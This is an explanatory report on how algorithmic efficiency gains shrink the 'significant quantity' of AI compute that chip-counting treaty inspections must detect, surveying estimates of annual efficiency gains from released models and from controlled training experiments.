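# How algorithmic efficiency gains shrink the significant quantity of AI compute over a treaty's life

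## What a significant quantity of AI compute is, and why it can shrink

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips, which only a handful of factories can make. Several groups have therefore drafted international agreements that would restrain AI development by controlling the chips: governments would declare what they hold, and inspectors would compare the declarations with what the factories have produced. Some chips will be missing from that comparison. Whether the gap matters depends on what somebody could do with the missing hardware. A treaty of this kind therefore needs a figure for the smallest amount of unaccounted compute with which a party could carry out the activity that the treaty exists to prevent. That amount is the significant quantity of AI compute. ("Compute" is the field's word for computing power, whether one means the machines or the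 work they do.)

The term "significant quantity" comes from nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states are turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. The analogy works well for the bookkeeping but poorly for the quantity itself, because nuclear inspectors still use uranium values from 1980, whereas AI researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computation.

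### The nuclear original

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making an explosive device "cannot be excluded". The value is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below 20 percent. These figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would lose in conversion and manufacture, and the glossary distinguishes them from critical masses.

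People often describe the significant quantity as the minimum for a bomb, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects that it is no such thing. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. The IAEA's figure is a planning number. Inspectors have to visit a plant often enough that nobody can divert one significant quantity between visits, so if the agency cut the plutonium value from 8 kg to 4 kg it would need about twice as many inspections. Moore thinks that the cost makes any revision politically charged. (Critics want one all the same: a paper that the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center published repeats a proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values about eightfold.)

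The definition for AI compute is stricter than the nuclear one because it specifies the minimum. Following the nuclear practice of choosing a round number that inspectors have the resources to enforce might produce a figure well above that minimum.

Time matters as well as quantity. The IAEA estimates that a state needs 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components, one to three months if it starts with irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months if it starts with low enriched uranium. A longer conversion gives inspectors more time to notice. The training run is the equivalent step for AI chips, because a party with a hidden cluster has no finished model until the run ends, and a small cluster takes a long time to complete the run.

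### An inventory account for chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must check that declared uses of large-scale compute obey the rules and that there are no undeclared uses. Chip inventory accounting serves the second task, which includes ruling out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips.

Its method is ordinary bookkeeping, and nuclear inspectors have used it for decades. They start from the last physical count, add everything that has come in, subtract everything that has gone out, and arrive at a book inventory. Then they count again. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". For chips the equation reads:

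unaccounted chips = (opening count + chips made or received − chips sent away or destroyed) − closing count

A draft treaty already contains most of the entries. It appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work toward AI far smarter than humans. Under the draft, each country registers its chip clusters within 120 days, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers where these exist, and updates the register at least every 90 days. Governments give the treaty's technical body at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of chips. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and a broken chip counts as working until they certify its destruction. *Mechanisms to Verify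 International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) adds chain-of-custody records along the supply chain and inventory audits at the factories.

The IAEA distinguishes between plants that handle loose material, such as powder or solution, and stores of separate items. At a plant that handles loose material, the recorded and measured amounts never match exactly, because every measurement has some error. For plutonium reprocessing, the agency expects an uncertainty of about 1 percent, so at a plant that processes 800 kg between counts, the normal error alone is about as large as one significant quantity. In a store of separate items, the two amounts should match exactly, and any difference calls for an investigation.

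Chips can be counted individually, so in principle every one should be accounted for. The main difficulty is the initial count. Factories had made millions of AI chips before anybody proposed registering them, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for even after extensive tracing. Smugglers have also diverted chips from legitimate supply chains and resold them in China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has used indictments and press investigations to estimate how many. Scher and colleagues would also let owners keep small groups of chips outside the declared facilities.

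Inspectors therefore need a tolerance, which is the amount of unaccounted compute they accept before treating a discrepancy as a possible violation. An early proposal, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), left this amount vague, with the aim of verifying that "not many" cutting-edge chips are in use at undeclared locations. The tolerance must be a specific number below the significant quantity, or else a party could collect enough chips for a violation while still passing inspection.

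A hypothetical country begins the year with 1,000,000 chips, receives 300,000, exports 50,000 and destroys 20,000. Its records should show 1,230,000 chips, but inspectors find 1,229,200. The 800-chip discrepancy is less than a tenth of a percent of the total, which would be acceptable in most warehouses. Whether it is acceptable under a treaty depends on how much training 800 chips can do.

### From operations to chips

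Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. Computing speed, by contrast, is the number of operations a chip performs each second (FLOP per second).

Chips differ in speed, so inspectors need a common unit. They usually use the H100-equivalent, which is the amount of hardware that matches the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Scher and colleagues set that speed at 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Nvidia's newer GB200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so a country that loses 26 GB200s has lost roughly 65 H100-equivalents.

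The conversion from operations to chips is a single division:

chips needed = training compute / (usable operations per second per chip × seconds of running time)

A chip's usable speed is lower than its theoretical speed because no training run keeps its chips fully busy. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator gets half the theoretical speed and uses an 8-bit format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast as in 16-bit. The halving and doubling cancel, so each chip provides close to 10^15 usable operations per second.

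MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the standard example of sixteen H100s, which perform about 1.6 × 10^16 usable operations per second, or nearly 1.4 × 10^21 a day. They reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. MIRI considers a run that long unprecedented and thinks somebody might detect it.

A violator with four times as many chips needs a quarter of the time. In 180 days, or about 15.6 million seconds, one H100 running at 10^15 operations per second performs 1.56 × 10^22 FLOP, so about 64 of them could perform 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty had to keep 10^24 FLOP out of reach, and inspectors could count on discovering any secret run within six months, the significant quantity would be about 64 H100s. The invented country's 800 missing chips would be more than twelve times that quantity. To stay below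 it, the country could lose no more than about one chip in 19,000.

Satellites would not make up for a poor count at this scale either. Koopmanschap and Barten find that outside observers can mostly detect a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, if nobody is trying to hide it. A facility of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter shipping container, and its air conditioning looks like that of any shop or office.

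### What the treaty drafts assume

The 10^24 figure comes from one draft, and the limits in other drafts differ from it by up to a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four proposals, all from 2025: the one by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column uses the conversion above, at 10^15 usable operations per second.

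| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Monitoring or licensing from | H100s that reach the prohibition in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP; 16 H100-equivalents | about 64 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | about 640 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP per second | about 64,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP; 10^18 FLOP per second | about 64,000 |

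A legal limit is only a proxy for the significant quantity, the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model. Negotiators can set the limit at any number, but their choice doesn't change the amount needed, and MIRI says nobody knows what that is. MIRI's own limit is slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), which MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. It set the limit low as a precaution and still calls it a gamble.

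A violator may also be able to start from an existing model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the weights (the learned parameters) of many of them. Their draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of such models, which six or seven H100s could reach in 180 days. If such training can produce the capability that a treaty is meant to prevent, the significant quantity is much smaller than the headline limit suggests.

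### What makes the number fall

The number of chips in the conversion can fall because training takes fewer operations, each chip performs more operations per second, or the run lasts longer. These causes require different remedies.

Faster chips are the easiest to deal with, because a treaty can count H100-equivalents instead of physical chips. A chip twice as fast as an H100 then counts as two, so the treaty doesn't grow laxer with each hardware generation. The correction is imperfect because it rests on rated speed, and a developer who moves from a 16-bit to an 8-bit format gets about twice as many operations from the same rated hardware. The two-year run on 16 H100s would take four years at 16 bits and the same 50 percent utilization. Memory matters too, though Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed.

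How long a violator runs its chips depends on its patience and the risk of discovery. Sixteen H100s running undisturbed for ten years would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the strictest limit in the table, and Scher and colleagues expect that their proposed halt might have to last for decades. Counting chips differently doesn't correct for this, so inspectors have to assume a longest run that could escape them, and the significant quantity depends on that assumption.

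Better model designs, training procedures and data reduce the number of operations that a given capability requires. This improvement is called algorithmic efficiency. It does not show up in any inventory, because the chips and their rated speed do not change. Yet the same missing chips become sufficient for a capability they were insufficient for a few years before. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a treaty's threshold has to come down over time to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities.

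One can describe the same progress from the other side, as MIRI does when it warns that future models trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable than present ones. For setting a tolerance it is more convenient to hold the dangerous capability fixed and to ask how the compute for it changes. The annual efficiency factor, *g*, is the number by which that compute is divided each year. If a capability needs C₀ operations when the treaty begins, then after *t* years it needs

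C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If g = 1, the requirement stays the same. If g = 3, roughly the value that MIRI takes from an analysis of released models, the requirement falls to a third after one year and to a ninth after two. The number of H100-equivalent chips needed for a training run of fixed length falls by the same factor.

If the dangerous amount today were 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit of Scher and colleagues, then at g = 3 that margin would disappear in a little over four years, even if nobody changed the limit or made another chip. A violator can also finish sooner by waiting for better methods. With 16 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP started today takes 730 days. A violator who waits a year needs only a third of the operations, trains for about 243 days, and finishes four months earlier. Waiting helps only if the better methods reach the violator, which depends on whether research continues.

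All of this concerns the compute needed to train a model. Running a finished model takes more compute for every answer, and the price of an answer can fall for reasons unrelated to training, so falling prices for AI services don't measure *g*. The two kinds of compute are partly linked, because a developer can sometimes make up for less training by letting the model compute longer on each problem. MIRI lists the size of this effect among the unknowns. A treaty against the mass use of an existing model would also need a different kind of significant quantity, one that measures speed rather than total compute, because the concern would be how many copies of the model hidden chips can run at once.

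## What the record of released models shows about falling compute needs

Measuring *g* would be simple if somebody trained a model to the same ability every year, using that year's best methods and as little compute as possible, but nobody does. Developers train models to sell them or to publish results, and a new model usually differs from its predecessor in size, data and method at once. Anyone who estimates *g* from released models therefore has to work out how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute.

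The earliest well-known estimate came close to the simple measurement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented popular open-source models and found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. The seventh root of 44 gives a *g* of about 1.7. They also found that a translation model from 2017 matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, which is nearly fourfold a year. The tasks differ, and the second comparison spans the arrival of the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all present language models.

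### A scaling law with a date in it

To get a comparable figure for language models in general, Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one known as the Penn Treebank. They compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token (a word or part of one). For 231 of the models, dating from 2012 to 2023, they also had the publication date, parameter count and training set size.

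They started from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to training experiments:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the two fractions shrink as the model and its training set grow. The remaining letters are constants. Nothing in this formula depends on the date, so Ho and colleagues let every parameter and every token count for more as the years pass:

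N_eff = N × e^(a·t) and D_eff = D × e^(b·t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls each year by a factor of *g* = e^(a+b). The fit relies on comparisons between models of similar size from different years. If a model from 2021 predicts text better than one from 2017 with the same N and D, the difference appears in the fit as an effect of the later date.

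The team tried about 90 variants of the formula and tested each on models that it had left out of the fit. Their preferred variant halves the required compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The paper's summary rounds this to 8 months and an interval of about 5 to 14. A halving time of h months corresponds to

g = 2^(12/h)

so 8 months means a *g* of 2.8, 14 months means 1.8, and 5 months means 5.3 (the unrounded 4.5 months gives 6.3). This is the usual source for the round figure of threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, which matches the interval.

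That interval is already wide, since the compute needed for a fixed capability takes about four years to fall tenfold at *g* = 1.8 and less than a year and a half at 5.3. It also understates the uncertainty, because it holds only if the preferred formula is right. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best variants, the median hardly moved (7.8 months), but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to values of *g* from 1.6 to 256.

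The efficiency trend is hard to estimate largely because developers increased training compute about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023 while methods were also improving, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Compounding the trend over those years gives a 22,000-fold saving, but the data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold one. Such an example would be hard to find because few early researchers trained anything on a large scale. But Ho and colleagues also warn that some innovations may help large models much more than small ones, in which case the full saving would not apply to small models.

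The formula also assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date, which is false. Anson Ho, the lead author, revisits this assumption in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI's newsletter. He reports researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. If that means a ninth of the exponential growth rate, *g* would be about 1.1. Ho calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

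### What newer models add

Predicting Wikipedia text is a poor test of the abilities that matter for a treaty, and the data predate models trained to reason at length before answering. Later estimates use benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most are useful for only a year or two, until the best models get nearly everything right.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining 38 benchmarks into one scale. Some models had taken both easy and hard tests, so the tests could be ranked against each other, and each of 179 models received a single capability score C. The researchers then assumed that

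C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability that a developer gains from more compute, and b stands for the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, then g = e^(Δb/k).

Finding *k* requires models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. Enough information was available for three such families: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. Their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so *g* is about 6.

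The estimate of *g* depends on those twelve models. It is 4 with k from Llama 2 alone and 20 with k from Llama 3.1 alone. Across the three families the estimates run from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also uses model families (Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5), but measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its estimate is lower, about 3.5 a year.

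A cruder method needs no theory of how compute produces capability. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, he selected the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to their compute by release date, and its slope gives *g* for that level. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median across levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, using weights he chose by judgment, was about 60-fold. He expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

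He checked the result on two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The later one used about a tenth as much training compute and scored higher, which is equivalent to compute needs falling about 40-fold a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample of 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They allowed each main developer its own efficiency level, which partly answers Whitfill's objection. The efficiency progress shared across developers was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year.

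The smallest training compute that reached a modest fixed score fell much faster than that. Mertens and colleagues used a score of 15 percent, after correcting for guessing. The minimum fell 50-fold among ten major developers and almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. A model had already passed the score in January 2023, so the fall took at most 26 months. The minimum therefore fell at least 6-fold a year among the major developers and at least about 60-fold a year with small developers included.

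Record lows should be treated with caution, though. Even after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. When hundreds of teams release models, the one that reaches a given score with the least compute may do so through specialization or luck on one test, as well as through methods others could reuse.

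Other evidence suggests much slower change. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. It estimated a boundary near the top of the scores that models achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute (pre-training is the long main run, before developers fine-tune the model). On four of the six tasks, the boundary estimated from older models still fitted later ones, with an error below 2 percent, but the boundary for mathematical reasoning kept advancing. Taken at face value, these results put *g* close to 1 on most of the tasks. However, the boundary leaves out the few models that score highest for their compute, and a capable violator might be able to build one.

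### The dispute over the 60-fold figure

Scher's estimate drew detailed criticism, much of it about how unstable the results were. The estimated compute requirement fell twofold a year at one score level and 30,000-fold at another. Each trend line was fitted to a handful of models, sometimes only two. Ho's review for Epoch AI gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute, which extrapolates to a 5^12-fold reduction a year, or more than 200 million-fold. Scher replied that he didn't trust any particular number either, but that nearly all reasonable ways of splitting the data gave a yearly reduction between 10-fold and 100-fold, well above the threefold he had believed before.

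One critic suspected that two wastefully trained models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, had set the starting points too high. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result. Another concern was that some scores for older models were only estimates by the index's publisher. Limiting the data to July 2024 onward, when most scores came from actual tests, gave a median of about 17 and a weighted average of about 70.

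The objections to the benchmarks are harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly tune models for well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. Both make the later, smaller models look better than they are. Scher accepted these limitations without trying to quantify them. Ho thinks that tuning should lower one's estimate only slightly, since the models also get better at other things.

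Reasoning models raise a different problem because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which moves part of the compute from training the model to running it. In Scher's own Qwen comparison, the newer model took far less training compute but cost more to run on the tests because it used many more tokens. Scher replied that reasoning is just another new training method, as the Transformer was, and that running costs are small beside a serious attacker's budget. He cited an experiment in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. His critic thought costs would matter more for tasks at the edge of what models can do.

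Scher's argument is the stronger one for a treaty on training. A violator that has finished training can run the model on the same hidden chips, and will have too few only if it needs a great many copies or very long chains of reasoning. But because the newer model takes more compute to run, training compute alone understates how much it needs overall.

Some models are distilled, meaning that developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model's training compute looks tiny because the count leaves out the compute used to train the large model, so Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models. Scher thought excluding them would be a mistake for his purpose, because developers will normally use whatever models already exist and public information seldom reveals which models are distilled. He allowed for exceptions to developers using existing models, such as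 when a company cuts off a rival's access.

The two sides' final forecasts were fairly close. Scher forecast that the least compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026. The same critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold, but expected the benchmark to overstate real progress. The critic also agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of catching up.

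### How much of the trend is better data

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review, which covers all training compute, is that compute needs fall 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from one day to the next. The published error bars run from about 1.1 to 300. He still favors a figure of several-fold a year because it is consistent with the results of different methods and because individual cases support it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, scores much better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge, with about the same amount of training compute. Ho calculates that this is a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

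Ho doubts, however, that new algorithms account for most of the efficiency gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at a tenfold gain per year the later model should be about a million times more efficient. Yet the two designs have a lot in common. He suspects that most of the gain came from data. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages, but now they filter the text, adjust the mixture, pay experts to write material and add AI-generated text. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

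Distillation can account for a large part of such a gain in one step. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of the model it learned from and took 3 percent of the compute to train. Ho isn't sure that distillation is enough to explain the gain, because some of the studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

For a treaty, better data and better algorithms differ in what a violator must obtain. A good dataset is a file that a violator can copy, but distillation requires access to a stronger model, which a government could in principle restrict.

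*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay whose author claims no expertise in training language models, is more skeptical. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, researchers' changes to architectures and training procedures since 2018 have improved compute efficiency by less than a factor of ten in total, or about 30 percent a year.

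The essay explains the 8-month halving time by arguing that the two big changes save proportionally more compute in larger models. Suppose the Transformer saves ten times more compute at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018. If developers had adopted it in 2018 and then only built bigger models, a method like that of Ho and colleagues would still register a further tenfold gain by 2025, even though nobody had improved an algorithm. This argument rests on small-scale training experiments, and Ho largely accepts it but doubts that one can extrapolate so far from them.

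Readers of the essay objected that the experiments covered only a few innovations. Recent models from DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi series use many others, and one new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) may by itself halve the compute needed. Another objection was that Ho and colleagues had models of many sizes from the years after 2018, so their fit could in principle separate the effect of scale from that of time, although the result would be noisy.

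As a check, the essay also compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold fall in seven years. The essay's guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better use of the hardware 2.5, better algorithms 5 and better data 8. Only better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of 40. Over seven years that is a *g* of about 1.7, the same as Hernandez and Brown's figure for image classifiers. The split is guesswork, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by present standards, but the comparison illustrates how a large fall in cost can go with a modest *g*.

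*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines what follows if algorithmic gains come mainly at large scales. Economists and AI researchers usually treat algorithmic progress as a remainder, the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. If the gains do depend on scale, they are wrong to treat that remainder as a steady multiplier that applies to every training run. In the extreme case, better algorithms yield no further gains once compute stops growing.

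If efficiency gains are smaller at small scale, that would help a treaty, because a violator with a few dozen hidden chips works at a small scale. It would also weaken estimates based on ever-larger models. It would have less effect on the estimates of Scher and of Mertens and colleagues, who tracked models that reached a fixed score with less and less compute.

### The cost of running a model

For a treaty against the mass use of an existing model, the relevant rate is how fast the compute needed for an answer of a given quality falls each year. The main evidence for this rate is prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of running a benchmark at a fixed level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Prices per token have fallen faster, by 9-, 40- and 900-fold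 a year at three capability levels that Epoch AI examined, but they don't account for newer models using more tokens per answer.

A falling price also reflects cheaper chips and stronger competition between sellers, neither of which helps somebody with a fixed stock of hidden hardware. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining fall was about threefold a year. At that rate, a workload that takes 9,000 hidden chips when a treaty begins would take 1,000 two years later.

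*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts this figure and attributes most of it to distillation. One reader objected that distillation should produce only a single jump. The author replied that large models keep improving, so a small model distilled from this year's large model will be better than one of the same size distilled from last year's. If so, the threefold rate depends on somebody continuing to train better large models, and a treaty that stopped such training would slow it.

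The compute needed to run models would matter for automated AI research, among other activities. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models whether AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if AI systems did a growing share of AI research with a fixed stock of chips. It does in 49 percent of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli takes that rate from earlier literature and notes that the estimates there differ by a factor of ten. Other work since June 2026 has also relied on older figures. *The Closing Window* (2026), which considers how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range of 3 to 60 for training, taken from Ho's and Scher's publications. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, with entries up to September 2026,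 lists no estimate of the rate newer than Ho's review.

### The rate that a treaty needs

People use "algorithmic progress" both for the contribution of better methods to the best models and for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance. The two can differ greatly. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to the amount of training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold for the top models in their sample. In the same sample, the compute needed to reach a modest fixed score fell at least 50-fold. An official who read only the frontier result could therefore underestimate how much a few hundred missing chips matter.

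A tolerance depends on catch-up progress, because the dangerous capability stays fixed. The estimates tend to be higher when they follow the most efficient models:

| Estimate | Models that it follows | *g* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at a fixed accuracy | 1.7 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models in general | 2.8 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models in general | 3 to 4 | none given |
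| Ho, Denain and colleagues | The most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Cheapest model at a fixed score | at least 6 (major developers), about 60 (all) | none given |
| Scher | Cheapest models at fixed scores | 16 (median), about 60 (weighted) | 2 to 200 (his forecast) |

For a violator who can use published research and existing models, a tenfold fall in compute needs each year is a reasonable central value. It is Ho's best guess and is slightly below the two forecasts that came out of the dispute over Scher's estimate. Threefold is a sensible low case and 60-fold a high one. All of these rates come from years when thousands of researchers worked freely and published much of what they found.

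Catch-up rates also come from capabilities that some model had already shown. Developers trying to match an existing model know the goal is attainable, often know roughly how somebody reached it, and can frequently train on the model's outputs. If no model yet has the capability a treaty is meant to prevent, a violator has none of these advantages, and C₀ is itself a guess. The rates would then overstate the danger until somebody built the first such model, and would apply after that.

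Negotiators would also have to match *g* to the way they chose C₀. The first model to reach a capability often uses much more compute than it needs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and scored in the same band on Scher's index, but by the available estimates it took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. A week of algorithmic progress would not explain that gap. If Grok 3 had been the dangerous model and negotiators had used its training compute as C₀, their tolerance would have been about ten times too high from the start, before any further algorithmic progress.

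## What controlled training experiments show

Researchers can use experiments to separate effects that are mixed together in released models. In an ablation, they replace one component of a modern training recipe with its older version, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. If it needs twice as much, the newer version of the component has a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

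A single number is enough only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function of compute. Suppose a model trained by the old method on C operations performs as well as one trained by the new method on

C / f(C)

operations. Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale. If f(C) rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent.

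### Small gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. Most of the components they tested made little difference. A newer activation function (the formula that shapes each artificial neuron's output) improved efficiency by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by 1.44. Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, changed the result by less than 5 percent. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals gave the largest single gain, a factor of 1.87.

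They then built a "retro" Transformer with four components set back to roughly the 2017 recipe. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times more efficient. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading kind of language model before 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. They explain the gap by analogy with cars. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one part at a time therefore exaggerates what each part contributed.

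For some innovations, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other research instead of running their own tests. These gains were about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 times for better data and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. They bring the total gain at small scale to about 76 times, which is probably too high because it again multiplies separate gains. The trend that Ho and colleagues fitted to released models implies a gain of 22,000 times.

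Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports a similar experiment on a larger model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations.

### Two gains that grow with scale

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they took the best loss at each level of compute and fitted

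L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. The two Transformers therefore improve with compute at almost the same rate, while the LSTM falls further and further behind. Setting the modern Transformer's curve equal to the LSTM's gives an f(C) that grows as C^0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At a loss of 5.3 the advantage was 7.9-fold (the same measurement as above), and at a stricter 4.4 it was 29-fold.

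An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of it, whereas a Transformer has direct access to all the earlier tokens when it processes each new one.

The other scale-dependent gain is Chinchilla scaling, the rule that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion as compute grows. An earlier rule, from Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, put most of the extra compute into parameters. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it, by assuming the newer rule is correct and working out how much compute the older one wastes. The waste is small for the model sizes Kaplan's team studied and grows for larger ones. Nobody knows how closely developers followed the older rule, so the historical gain could be larger or smaller than calculated.

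Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. The Transformer contributes a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling 3.7 and everything else 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88 percent of the total. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain each year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8-fold for Ho and colleagues. A factor of 6.5 between the two totals remains unexplained and could come from better data, innovations that the experiments missed or an error in the exponents.

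### Why estimates of the Transformer's gain differ

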